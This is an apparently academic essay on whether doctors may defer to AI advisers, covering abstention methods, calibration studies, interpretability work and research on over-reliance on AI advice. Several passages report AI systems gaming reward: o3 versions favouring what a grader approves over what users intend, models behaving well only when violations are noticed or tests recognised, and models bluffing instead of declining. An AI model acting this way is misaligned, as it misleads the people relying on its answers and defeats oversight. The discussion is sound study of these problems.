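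Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training by reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not usually produce a system that values reward. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, they strengthen the routines that recognise and fetch it. Similarly, rewarding a language model for saying "I don't know" in the right cases might build a routine that detects missing evidence and prevents an answer. Sarma's account of training does not show that this routine would have to weigh stopping against pleasing the user.

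A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes Turner as restricting the claim to certain methods, including PPO, a common way of training language models on ratings. These methods adjust a system's habits directly, without making it predict the results of its actions. The contributor doubts that the claim covers humans or any other capable agent, because such agents predict results and choose between them. Another contributor thinks the claim fails even for PPO, because training can produce an inner algorithm that does its own learning.

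There is some evidence that training can produce a system that pursues reward. Baum and colleagues report that during one training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions increasingly prioritised what the grader would approve of over what developers or users intended. But the strength of this tendency changed during training, and the model in the harmful-requests experiment rarely complied until researchers trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. If pursuing reward followed from the mathematics of optimisation, as Sarma claims, it should not depend so much on the choice of tasks.

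### Evolution and medical school

People also seem to be products of optimisation, so Sarma has to explain why the argument doesn't deny them agency. Sarma replies that natural selection shaped human beings but does not control what they do from moment to moment. They inherited mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, but that now work in their own way. Some of these, at the front of the brain, let a person override the pull of a reward. An executive chasing higher earnings can therefore still stop short of fraud, and does wrong if she doesn't.

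This is a good reply, but it seems to apply to language models too. If a process that selects for reproduction can produce a mechanism for stopping, a process that selects for high ratings might do so too. Sarma would have to show that training on ratings controls a model's behaviour much more completely than evolution controls a person's. That may be true, because developers adjust a model's parameters directly, while evolution only favours some designs over others across generations. But it would be a finding about particular models rather than a mathematical necessity.

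People also learn from reward within their own lifetimes. Ainslie (2024) argues that natural selection is too slow to set behavioural goals, so these goals must depend on patterns of reward. A medical student learns when to say "I don't know" partly from exam marks and from a consultant's approval or scorn. If learning from reward made real stopping impossible, she would lose the ability to stop during her training.

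Sarma also considers the theory that the brain works by minimising a quantity called free energy, which would make everything people do a kind of optimisation. Sarma replies that one can describe any behaviour as optimisation by choosing suitable assumptions, so the description settles nothing. But by the same reasoning, describing a language model as an optimiser doesn't settle whether it can stop.

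### What failures can show

According to Sarma, no outside observer can prove that the alarm is present, even in a human, but observers can prove that it is absent by examining a system's characteristic failures. Language models tell users what they want to hear, give reasons that did not produce their conclusions, and invent facts, such as the court decisions that lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*.

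People do all these things too. In Hofling's experiment, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give a patient an overdose that a stranger had ordered. If a failure to stop proves that there is no alarm, the nurses had none. Sarma would say that they had one and failed to use it, but someone could say the same about a language model that invents a court case. Sarma can distinguish the two only by claiming that the model's design makes stopping impossible, and that claim needs independent grounds, because the failures themselves are equally good evidence against both.

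Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, assumes the opposite, that someone can break a norm and still be committed to it. Otherwise nobody could be to blame for breaking one. Fleig-Goldstein takes from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami the view that a committed person must be ready to accept criticism and try to do better, and then proposes a test that uses only behaviour. A system is committed to a goal if, when its own limitations change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps pursuing the goal as well as it can. For example, a haematologist who usually answers from memory might look everything up after a bad night. If he does this when he is tired but not when he is in a hurry, his commitment is real but limited.

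This test suits a family doctor better than an alarm that nobody can detect does, and a machine could pass it. It is very demanding if "as well as it can" is taken literally, since few doctors choose the best possible way of thinking for every level of tiredness. A system could also adapt very well while pursuing a bad goal, so the doctor would still need to know that its goal was to give correct advice.

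Fleig-Goldstein also allows commitments to vary in strength, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes AI systems as exercising "some degree of agency". Sarma insists that there are no degrees, because a halt either overrides everything else or it doesn't. That may be true of a single halt, but advisers can still differ in how much pressure it takes to keep them from stopping. One may stop reliably when a caller is merely impatient but give way when his job is at risk.

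### A capacity that nobody uses

A haematologist who can suspend judgment but never does is no safer than one who can't. In the example of the hundred calls, answering every call led to a loss of 130 units, whether or not the haematologist could suspend judgment. A receptionist who knew nothing about clotting could have used a printed list of unfamiliar kinds of patient to send those twenty calls to a better-informed colleague, reducing the loss to 60.

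Sarma partly accepts this. A person who fails to use the alarm is, in Sarma's words, "temporarily operating as an instrument", and others should treat them as one until they recover. So the family doctor should not defer to a haematologist whose alarm isn't working at the time. Deference would then have to be legitimate because the haematologist is using the capacity, or probably is, and not simply because he has it.

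Sarma even accepts that people can lose the capacity to stop. Sarma warns of a "Convergence Crisis", in which organisations make professionals check AI outputs under time pressure until they look only for the expected format. People who fail to stop when they could, Sarma writes, may eventually become unable to. Elsewhere Sarma maintains that people always retain the ability to notice and reverse this decline, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can lose the capacity. If some professionals can lose it, being human doesn't guarantee that a professional meets Sarma's condition, and a colleague on the phone can't easily tell whether they do.

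### Blood tests

Doctors also act on the results of machines that have never suspended judgment. When the laboratory reports a creatinine level, the family doctor doesn't check the chemistry and couldn't if she tried. If this counts as deferring to the machine, Sarma's condition is not necessary for legitimate deferral. Sarma would say that the doctor is using an instrument. A microscope contributes to a diagnosis, but the doctor who looks through it bears all the responsibility.

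The second description is natural, since an analyser offers no opinion about what to do. But it makes Sarma's conclusion weaker than it sounds. The doctor is entitled to act on the result because people have tested the method and know roughly how often it is wrong. If a language model could estimate the risk of a bleed as reliably, and had been tested as thoroughly, she would be equally entitled to use its estimate. Sarma would still deny that the model had any "normative authority", but the doctor could believe the estimate without it.

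A recommendation to pause apixaban for two days differs from the system's figures because it depends on a judgment about how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. No test could show that an instrument had measured this correctly. The doctor can treat the figures as instrument readings, but if she also accepts the recommendation, she has left the choice of which risk to run to the system.

Laboratories do withhold results in some cases. If red blood cells burst in the tube, they release potassium and make the reading too high, so many laboratories have their analysers check for this and suppress the result when they detect it. The analyser applies a rule that people who understood the problem set in advance, rather than using judgment of its own.

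### Stopping a system from outside

Developers can do something similar with a language model by adding a filter that blocks certain outputs. Sarma replies that this is "external management" and that needing a filter confirms that the model can't govern itself. A filter also covers only the violations on its list, whereas someone who understands the principle behind a norm can recognise unlisted violations.

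The objection about lists is serious, but the source of the halt matters less to the patient. If pharmacy software won't release an apixaban plan until someone enters a recent creatinine clearance, it protects her whether or not the adviser had an alarm of his own. Sarma also says an institution could qualify as a genuine agent. A hospital's ability to stop consists largely of people checking each other, as when a pharmacist queries a doctor's prescription. If that counts as the hospital's own alarm, Sarma needs a reason why a model combined with an outside check could not count as a system with an alarm. The reason may be that such a system has no people in it, but Sarma's conditions are supposed to apply whatever a system is made of.

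Sarma agrees with Baum and colleagues that training on scores cannot give a model fixed boundaries, but dismisses external checks for the same reason they recommend them. Sarma cites GRACE, a design that separates a system's reasoning about norms from its pursuit of goals, as evidence that the model itself is deficient. Felix Jahn and Kevin Baum, who helped design GRACE and co-wrote *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, see the separation as the remedy. In their main example, an AI agent handles someone's email and must not reveal private messages. A gate holds every message to a recipient the owner has not authorised, and a person decides whether to make an exception. The agent can't send a held message itself, so confidentiality doesn't depend on the agent choosing to respect it.

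An external gate works best for actions that a program can identify, such as opening a file or sending money. Baum and colleagues admit that a gate is only approximate when someone has to recognise the violation in the content of a message, as when an agent paraphrases a secret. Giving advice without enough evidence is usually a violation of this kind. A program can easily check whether a clearance is below 25, but it could not easily detect that the studies behind a recommendation left out people like this patient in a way nobody had thought to list. An external check can therefore replace the adviser's doubt much more easily for known dangers than for unexpected ones.

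### Why colleagues trust each other

Baum and colleagues also offer a different explanation of trust between professionals, which is that others can hold a colleague to account afterwards even though nobody can watch what he does when alone. A trained model has no lasting interests that a sanction could harm, so this reason for trust doesn't apply to it. On this view, the family doctor may rely on the haematologist because the haematologist has something to lose, whether or not he has an alarm.

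This explains why professionals care about registration and reputation. But accountability can't be the only reason for trust, because it is weak for advice given by phone. Under the Kansas rule, the patient probably could not sue the haematologist, and the family doctor sees too few bleeds to tell whether his advice is good. Any reason she has to trust him must come partly from what she knows about his training and how he deals with questions he can't answer.

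### The argument without the proof

Part of Sarma's argument holds in a weaker form, although it does not show that language models are incapable of stopping. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that training on scores teaches a norm only as a penalty for violations that someone notices. They present this as a limit on what a system trained this way can hold. In the later *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, they and two co-authors restrict the claim to what the training encodes and selects for. They concede that something like a fixed boundary might form inside the network, but argue that the training does not select for one. *NormGym* (2026) offers some support from a related setting. It tested whether AI agents can learn the norms of an unfamiliar community and found that they learned only from their own violations, not from watching others follow or break the rules.

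Raters miss many unfounded answers. Someone who hasn't read PAUSE may well prefer "two days" to "I don't know" for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Suppose that raters notice an unfounded answer with probability d, that it gains G points when they miss it and loses L when they notice it, and that "I don't know" scores nothing. On average, the training favours the unfounded answer when

(1 − d)G > dL

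If raters notice 30% of unfounded answers, the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain to make bluffing a losing strategy, and if they notice only 5%, more than 19 times. Developers can raise the penalty, but to know how far, they would need to know how many unfounded answers the raters had missed.

This gives the family doctor a reason for caution that doesn't depend on alarms or agency. When a conscientious haematologist answers, she learns something from his not saying "I don't know". She should not draw the same conclusion from a language model's answer unless somebody has shown that the model holds back in cases like hers. She should be careful with people too, because Backus and Little found that experts who want to look competent have a motive to bluff. But she usually knows more about how a haematologist learned his job than about how a company trained its model.

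Researchers can test a model on questions with known answers and count how often it declines the ones it would get wrong. Baum and colleagues would warn that good behaviour on a test counts in a model's favour only if the model could not tell the test from real use. Their worry is most pressing for AI agents that can complete a task only by breaking a rule unnoticed. It is harder to see why training would make a system that only answers questions bluff in a clinic but not in a test. If a system did well on such tests, the family doctor could learn something from its willingness to answer, as she does with the haematologist. But the tests would cover only questions with known answers, so she could not use them to decide whether to accept the system's view of how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke.

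## Whether current AI systems can hold back an answer

AI systems can produce the words "I can't answer that," and chatbots often do, but this alone would not help the family doctor. A system that declined a random fifth of her questions would help her about as little as the haematologist who passed on twenty calls at random. She needs one that declines when it would otherwise be wrong, and researchers can test for this with questions whose answers they know. But such tests can't show why a system declines. It may be following a list its developers wrote, or something inside it may respond to its own lack of knowledge. Sarma's claim that these systems have no meta-level mechanism is about what happens inside them, so testing it also requires looking inside.

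### How engineers build abstention

Engineers call it abstention when a program withholds an answer, whatever the process behind it. They developed the basic methods for classifiers, programs that sort things into fixed categories. One of Schuster's examples is a program that labels tumours malignant or benign from their measurements. The simplest way to make a classifier abstain is to set a confidence threshold. The program assigns a label and estimates how likely it is to be right, and a second piece of code withholds the label if the estimate is below, say, 90%.

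Engineers can also build abstention into the training. A classifier learns by minimising its total penalty over examples with known answers. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and abstaining costs α, a number between 0 and 1. If the best label has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

1 − p > α, which means p < 1 − α

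If α, the penalty for abstaining relative to an error, is 0.1, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The haematologist had the same threshold for his hundred calls, where passing a call on did a tenth as much harm as an error. If there are only two labels, α must be below one half. Otherwise the program would never abstain, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time on average.

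A program trained like this can learn, without being told, which cases it can't classify. In an experiment that Schuster describes, researchers gave random labels to all the monkey pictures in a training set, but labelled none of them "abstain". The program still learned to abstain on monkeys. Typical monkey features stood out on a heat map showing which parts of a picture had influenced the program.

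Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones call for different methods. If a program trained only to identify dog breeds is shown a dog that looks half like a husky and half like a retriever, it will rate both breeds about equally likely, so a confidence threshold can stop it from answering. The threshold can miss a picture of a cat, because a case far from every training example may also be far from the boundary between categories, where a classifier's confidence is often highest. Engineers can therefore add a separate check that compares each new case with the training examples and rejects anything too different before the classifier runs. A program that advised on apixaban would need the threshold for the patient having a tooth extracted, and the separate check for the patient whose kidney function would have excluded her from PAUSE.

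Schuster argues that a program with an added threshold doesn't suspend judgment. It has already answered the question about the tumour, and the extra code answers a different question, whether the first answer is certain enough. A program that has learned to abstain comes closer to suspending judgment, because abstaining is one of its responses to the original question. Schuster's view seems too strict, because on Koriat and Goldsmith's account people also think of an answer first and then decide whether they are confident enough to give it. A haematologist who thinks "two days" and keeps it to himself is doing much the same as a program with a threshold.

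Schuster's preferred kind of program also poses a problem for Sarma's view that optimisation can't produce real stopping, because it abstains as a direct result of minimising a penalty. In practice, it has the advantage of being able to show which features of a case led it to abstain, such as the patient's kidney problems, which would be much more useful to the family doctor. A program with an added threshold can show only that its confidence was too low.

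### Passing a case to a clinician

A system can also pass the cases it is unsure about to a person. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, designed one that reads medical reports. A language model states the probability that a report describes a particular disorder. A second, much smaller program estimates the same probability from the numbers inside the language model's last layer, and the system averages the two estimates. If the average is p, its confidence is

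2 × |p − 0.5|

which is 0 at an even chance and 1 at certainty. Cases below a chosen threshold go to a clinician, together with the model's best reason for the diagnosis and its best reason against.

In one example, an MRI report describes a narrowing that presses on a nerve root in the lower back but never names the condition, foraminal stenosis. The language model puts the probability of stenosis at 60%. If the second program agreed, the confidence score would be 0.2, and the case would probably go to a clinician. The accompanying reasons make such a referral more like a colleague's doubt than a bare "I don't know".

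Strong and colleagues found that the system was better at choosing which cases to keep when it used the model's internal numbers as well as its written probability. The internal numbers therefore contained some information about likely errors that was missing from the written probability. The models were based on Llama 2, which is now old, but later research has found similar evidence.

Passing a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better with it than the AI system would. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites work suggesting that deferral in medicine moves errors around without removing them. It also explains that a language model's own probabilities are a poor basis for deciding what to pass on, because they are probabilities of the next piece of text. A model might divide its probability between "two days", "48 hours" and "stop on Tuesday", so the probability of "two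 days" doesn't show how likely a two-day pause is to be right.

Two AI systems that get equally many questions right can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is. Tang and Chen trained two versions of the same medical image model. One wrote its answers as text, and the other gave a probability to every option on a list. The two were about equally accurate, except that the text version was better at counting cells. But in three of the four kinds of task, the list version's probabilities matched how often it was right much more closely, with an error 9 to 126 times smaller. The list version also received more detailed training, so the format may not account for the whole difference, and Tang and Chen do not consider it ready for clinics.

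### Why guessing pays

Developers compare language models on standard tests, and most of these give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that work like this, including GPQA, a set of science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. A model therefore scores best on these tests by answering every question, however unsure it is.

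Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 four-option questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about ten more right by luck, and scores about 70. The usual scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses. If every wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score about 60 + 10 − 30, or 40.

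Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a large part of the reason why language models still hallucinate, which means stating plausible falsehoods. They want to change the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on, because adding a few tests of hallucination would leave the main incentive in place. The threshold formula gives the size of the penalty. If a right answer gains one point and a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer has to lose

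t / (1 − t)

points. That is one point for a threshold of 50%, as in the medical students' test in Berlin, and nine points for 90%.

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to decline more often, but not to decline in the right cases unless something in the model distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to the first stage of training, where errors are bound to occur if a model can't distinguish false statements from true ones. For those hallucinations, better scoring might only make the model decline many questions it could have answered.

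### Questions that nobody should answer outright

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that a careful adviser would not answer outright. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The family doctor's question about apixaban is incomplete in the same way if she leaves out the kidney results. Other questions contained a false assumption, concerned something nobody knows or depended on personal opinion. The researchers also deleted the information before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

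The researchers mainly measured how often each model declined to answer questions that had no good answer. A model that never answered would get a perfect score on that measure, so they also included questions with good answers. Models rarely declined those, which means their main fault was too little caution.

Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but held back on almost none of the questions in MediQ, a medical set. Size made hardly any difference in one family of models, though the largest was about fifty times the size of the smallest. Another language model judged whether each response counted as holding back, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

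Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from, and found that the extra training had reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. When the researchers gave one of them, s1, more room for its working, it got more questions right but did not abstain more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one set it abstained less. It sometimes made up facts missing from the question. A system like this could answer the doctor's question by assuming that her patient's kidneys were normal.

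The working often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. A reader who saw only the answer would be in the family doctor's position when the haematologist says "two days" to give her the number she wants.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. Training on example conversations and on preferences between answers mostly made it hold back more often when it should. The exception was questions with missing details, on which it held back far less often after the first stage, perhaps because the example conversations included few such questions. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could mark as correct, made it hold back less. Most of the decline did not occur during training on people's preferences, which Sarma blames. The results fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation better, since the later stage gave credit only for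 correct answers.

Telling the models to hold back, and describing when they should, made them do so more often without making them hold back on many more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this solves the underlying problem. But the instruction contains no information about any particular question, so the models must already have had some way to identify many of the unanswerable ones. They may have relied on superficial signs, such as the lack of numbers in a mathematics problem. The doctor's question would give no such sign, because it reads as complete.

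The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. The study also treats holding back as the right response to questions of opinion, which is debatable. A haematologist who thinks a stroke is worse than a bleed may reasonably say so, as long as he makes clear that the patient could see it differently. The models often gave a definite answer without acknowledging that another was possible.

### A newer model on medical questions

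Earlier work with MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, concluded that language models lack the metacognition that medical reasoning requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tests two OpenAI models on the same set. Some of the questions can't be answered, and others are missing the right answer. For each question, the models gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100% and a judgment about whether they needed more information.

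| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 58% | 82% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

A coin toss would give 50% in the third row, so the smaller model's confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The preprint's measure is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. The smaller model scored 0.318. If it had given 56.4% confidence for every answer, like the haematologist who says he is 87% sure every time, it would have scored 0.564 × 0.436, or 0.246, which is better. By the same calculation, gpt-5.5 would have scored 0.128 with constant confidence and actually scored 0.112. Its varying confidence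 therefore contained some information, though its wrong answers still had high confidence on average.

This improvement suggests that language models can learn when to hold back an answer. It is also some evidence against Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that stronger models are no better at this, although gpt-5.5 is newer as well as larger and the questions were different. The MetaMedQA questions are published, so gpt-5.5's training data may have included some of them.

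These figures also suggest how much the family doctor learns when a system answers her. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 questions like hers can't be answered on the information given, and that the system answers all the others. If it declines unanswerable questions as often as gpt-5.5 did, it will decline 28 of the 50 and answer the other 22. Getting an answer then lowers the chance that her question was unanswerable from 5% to about 2.3%. With the smaller model, the chance falls only to 3.8%, and with one that holds back as rarely as the models did on MediQ, it stays at about 5%.

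### The same questions for people and machines

These figures are weak evidence of whether machines are better or worse than doctors at holding back an answer, because the doctors and students in earlier studies answered different questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* describes a fairer comparison, in which people and several language models answered the same factual questions from unpublished datasets, so nobody could look up the answers. Before answering, both the people and the models estimated how well they would do, and afterwards they estimated how well they had done.

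Nearly everyone was overconfident, but every model except ChatGPT was better calibrated than the people. The models had no such advantage in discrimination. When the researchers compared whole groups, Gemini did slightly better than the people, and the other models did as well as the people. When they compared individual participants, the people did better than every model except Gemini. None of them did much better than chance.

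Answering the questions improved people's calibration but worsened it for all but one of the models. When people struggle with a set of questions, they seem to learn something about how well they did, but most of the models did not.

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, an older paper, compared people with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It reports that when trivia questions were easier, people tended to be surer of their right answers and less sure of their wrong ones. It did not find this pattern in GPT-4.

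### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine the calculations that lead a model to answer or decline. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its methods to a microscope and says neuroscience inspired them. Its researchers look for groups of numbers inside the network that correspond to recognisable ideas, and trace how these groups affect each other. They have good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its reasoning, since a model may give a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached another way.

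Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to IBM's summary, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default. A name it had learned about activated "known entity" circuits, which switched the refusal off. The researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, and the model declined. They then added internal signals of the kind a familiar name produces, and it began to invent details about him.

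This is stronger evidence than a test score because when the researchers changed the signal, the model's behaviour changed too. The refusal depends on a signal inside the model that varies with whether it has learned about the person, with no outside filter involved.

The signal tracks familiarity, however, rather than knowledge of particular facts. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when someone asks for a fact the model has not learned, and the model will then make something up. People make a similar mistake when they judge how much they know about a subject by how easily things come to mind, so the model and a haematologist are alike in relying on such a clue.

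If the same mechanism handles medical questions, it would be unlikely to stop the model from answering the family doctor. Apixaban is a common drug and hip replacement a common operation, so everything in her question is familiar. An adviser should hold back because she left out the kidney result. The model's failure to do so would fit the results from AbstentionBench, where models did well on questions about things nobody knows and badly on questions with missing details. But the Batkin experiment was about names, and the same circuits may not be responsible when a clinical question leaves something out.

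*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) comes closer to that case. It finds that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but often don't say when it can't be. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models have some monitoring but too little control. The paper also proposes a way to make them abstain more.

### Whether this counts as a meta-level mechanism

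The pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku can stop an answer, as a meta-level mechanism should, but it isn't clear that it monitors the model's thinking. It responds to a name in the question, much like the separate check that rejects a cat before the dog classifier runs. The signal described in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* looks more like monitoring, because no single word shows whether a problem can be solved, but it often fails to stop the answer. Sarma could fairly object that the argument requires a mechanism that does stop it.

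Sarma's stronger claim, that no variant of these systems could have such a mechanism, fits the evidence less well. Training produced a pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku that holds back an answer because the subject is unfamiliar. Other models have some internal sign of which questions they can't answer, and an instruction or a different kind of training changes how often they decline. The systems' failures to hold back answers look like faults that developers could reduce, and gpt-5.5's results suggest they have begun to.

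Sarma could still reply that none of this shows a fixed boundary, because the refusal about Michael Batkin is only one of many influences on the answer, and a strong enough opposing influence would overcome it. The experiment doesn't settle this. Recognising a name removes the reason for declining, as a kidney result would for the haematologist, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would give up caution for some other gain. A better test would be to train a model on tasks that reward answering, without teaching it anything new about the people in the questions, and see whether it still declined to describe someone who doesn't exist. It might not, since Baum and colleagues found that training a model on tasks that rewarded cheating made it much more willing to answer harmful requests.

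In *Computer Says*, an editorial in a bioethics journal, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma would judge a medical AI system by what it does. They deny that such systems have knowledge or self-awareness, so they don't think one could be humble in the way a doctor can. It can still behave humbly, for example by reporting that a patient's data are missing. They add that a system that is too cautious when the evidence is strong can mislead doctors, as an overconfident one can.

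For questions like those researchers have tested, the family doctor probably needs to know only how the system behaves. How it works internally matters more for questions unlike those tested, because a system that declines only when a question resembles the unanswerable examples in its training may try to answer a new kind of unanswerable question.

A system needs no internal signal to hold back the value judgment in the haematologist's advice. Starke and colleagues suggest that a system should mark a "scope boundary" when a recommendation also depends on the patient's own experience. Developers know in advance that the system has no information about how much this patient dreads a stroke, so they could design it to give the risks of a bleed and a clot and stop before recommending which risk to run.

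## On what terms a professional may rely on an AI system

A family doctor who gets an answer from an AI system can still decide that she doesn't know enough to act on it. If the system seldom withholds an answer, her willingness to make that judgment becomes the patient's main protection. There is some evidence that people become much less willing to make it once an AI system offers them an answer.

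### How AI advice affects people's willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their film quiz mainly to find out whether AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know." They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Some participants answered alone, and others had access to the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers asked about details that online text seldom mentions, such as the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, so that the model would almost always be wrong. If its answers had been good, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have been making sensible use of them.

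In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment the researchers showed people wrong answers they had collected from it earlier. This time, people working alone declined 44% of the questions, and those shown the model's answers declined 3%.

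In the other three experiments, some participants could win or lose 10 cents on each answer. In the fifth, the model's answer appeared automatically next to each question.

| | Declined, alone | Declined, with AI | Correct, alone | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Third experiment, no money at stake** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Third experiment, money at stake** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
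| **Fourth experiment, no money at stake** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Fourth experiment, money at stake** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Fifth experiment, no money at stake** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Fifth experiment, money at stake** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers where people would have left blanks. They were also much more confident. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people who answered alone.

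Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful with the model. They asked it for help less often (on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and got more answers right. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the share of questions they declined to answer also rose by about six percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to withhold an answer rather than their ability to do so. But most of the effect of AI advice remained even with money at stake. Under the payment rule in the fourth experiment, people who answered alone would have lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with AI advice about six cents.

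Sarma requires both parties to be able to suspend judgment. These results suggest that someone can keep that ability but hardly use it once they see an answer.

### Whether doctors would do the same

The participants may have had good reason to follow the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so anyone used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. A participant who thought the advice was more than 50% likely to be right was reasonable to follow it, even with money at stake. The experiments show that people relied on a bad source, but not that they reasoned badly about it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people decline to answer as few questions when the advice is usually correct.

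No group in these experiments got advice from a person, so any confident adviser might have produced some of the effect. Specialists had a similar influence on the English family doctors who read a recommendation to prescribe sleeping tablets. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. This suggests that their participants gave the model's advice unusual weight, but the earlier research used different tasks.

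Doctors also know far more about their patients than most people know about the Italian cartoon in the film quiz, and their mistakes have more serious consequences than losing 10 cents. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, gives some reason to think that higher stakes would make doctors less likely to follow bad advice. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people followed a machine's wrong recommendations less often when they had to account for their accuracy. Doctors always have to account for theirs. It is hard to say from a film quiz how far this protects them, especially since the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up.

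As a precaution, the doctor could write down her own answer, or "I don't know", before she looks at the system's. The film quiz did not test this, because participants answered only after they had seen the advice or had the chance to ask for it.

### What would entitle a system to deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities for their users. Lange prefers to define an authority as someone or something that is much better placed than the user to find the truth in some field, and is able and prepared to help. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities in some fields, which counts against requiring beliefs.

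The user of an AI system may have no idea how it arrives at its answers. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that patients are in the same position with their doctors. A patient can't follow most of a specialist's reasoning, but can reasonably act on it because institutions check that specialists are competent and can withdraw their licences if they are not. Ross argues that people could rely on an opaque AI system in a similar way if it were subject to comparable oversight.

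When Ross was writing, standards bodies had only begun to work out how to certify AI systems. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has since approved a system for detecting skin cancer that can work without a doctor. A licence to practise also rests on licensed doctors' long history of mostly proving trustworthy, and AI systems have no such history. Ross tentatively suggests counting a model's passes through its training data in place of years. This is unconvincing, because years of practice count in a doctor's favour only if they test her judgment on new patients, and repeated passes through the same data do not test a model on new cases.

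Ross also suggests building several models independently and checking whether they agree. If two haematologists both learned their schedule from PAUSE, the second adds little to the first's advice, and the same would be true of two models trained on the same text. Ross therefore asks for different designs and different data. This may be hard to arrange for language models, since their developers draw on much the same public writing.

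Even a reliable system would not always be the right choice. In important matters, Ross would allow an opaque system only if no transparent process, human or machine, could do the job equally well. Using one to answer the family doctor's question about apixaban would usually fail this test. She can follow the reasons a haematologist gives, so she gives up more than a patient would by consulting a system that can't explain itself. She would have a better case for using one in a remote practice where she couldn't reach a haematologist.

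Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that accuracy alone could never make a system an authority in medicine. They follow Dylan Popowicz in holding that a doctor's authority comes from the methods of medicine. A doctor knows how medical inquiry works, so she can tell a patient what counts as a good reason for believing something. Medicine tries to find out why things happen, whereas machine learning only finds correlations in data. They think doctors should treat AI systems as useful tools and keep the authority themselves.

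One objection is that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. Alex London makes a version of this objection, and Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine at least keeps trying to fill such gaps, for example with randomised trials. But a randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing why. If patients did better in a trial when their doctors used an AI system, that would be equally good evidence for using the system. Likewise, the family doctor may legitimately follow the haematologist's advice even though she can't explain why apixaban patients should stop two days before surgery rather than four.

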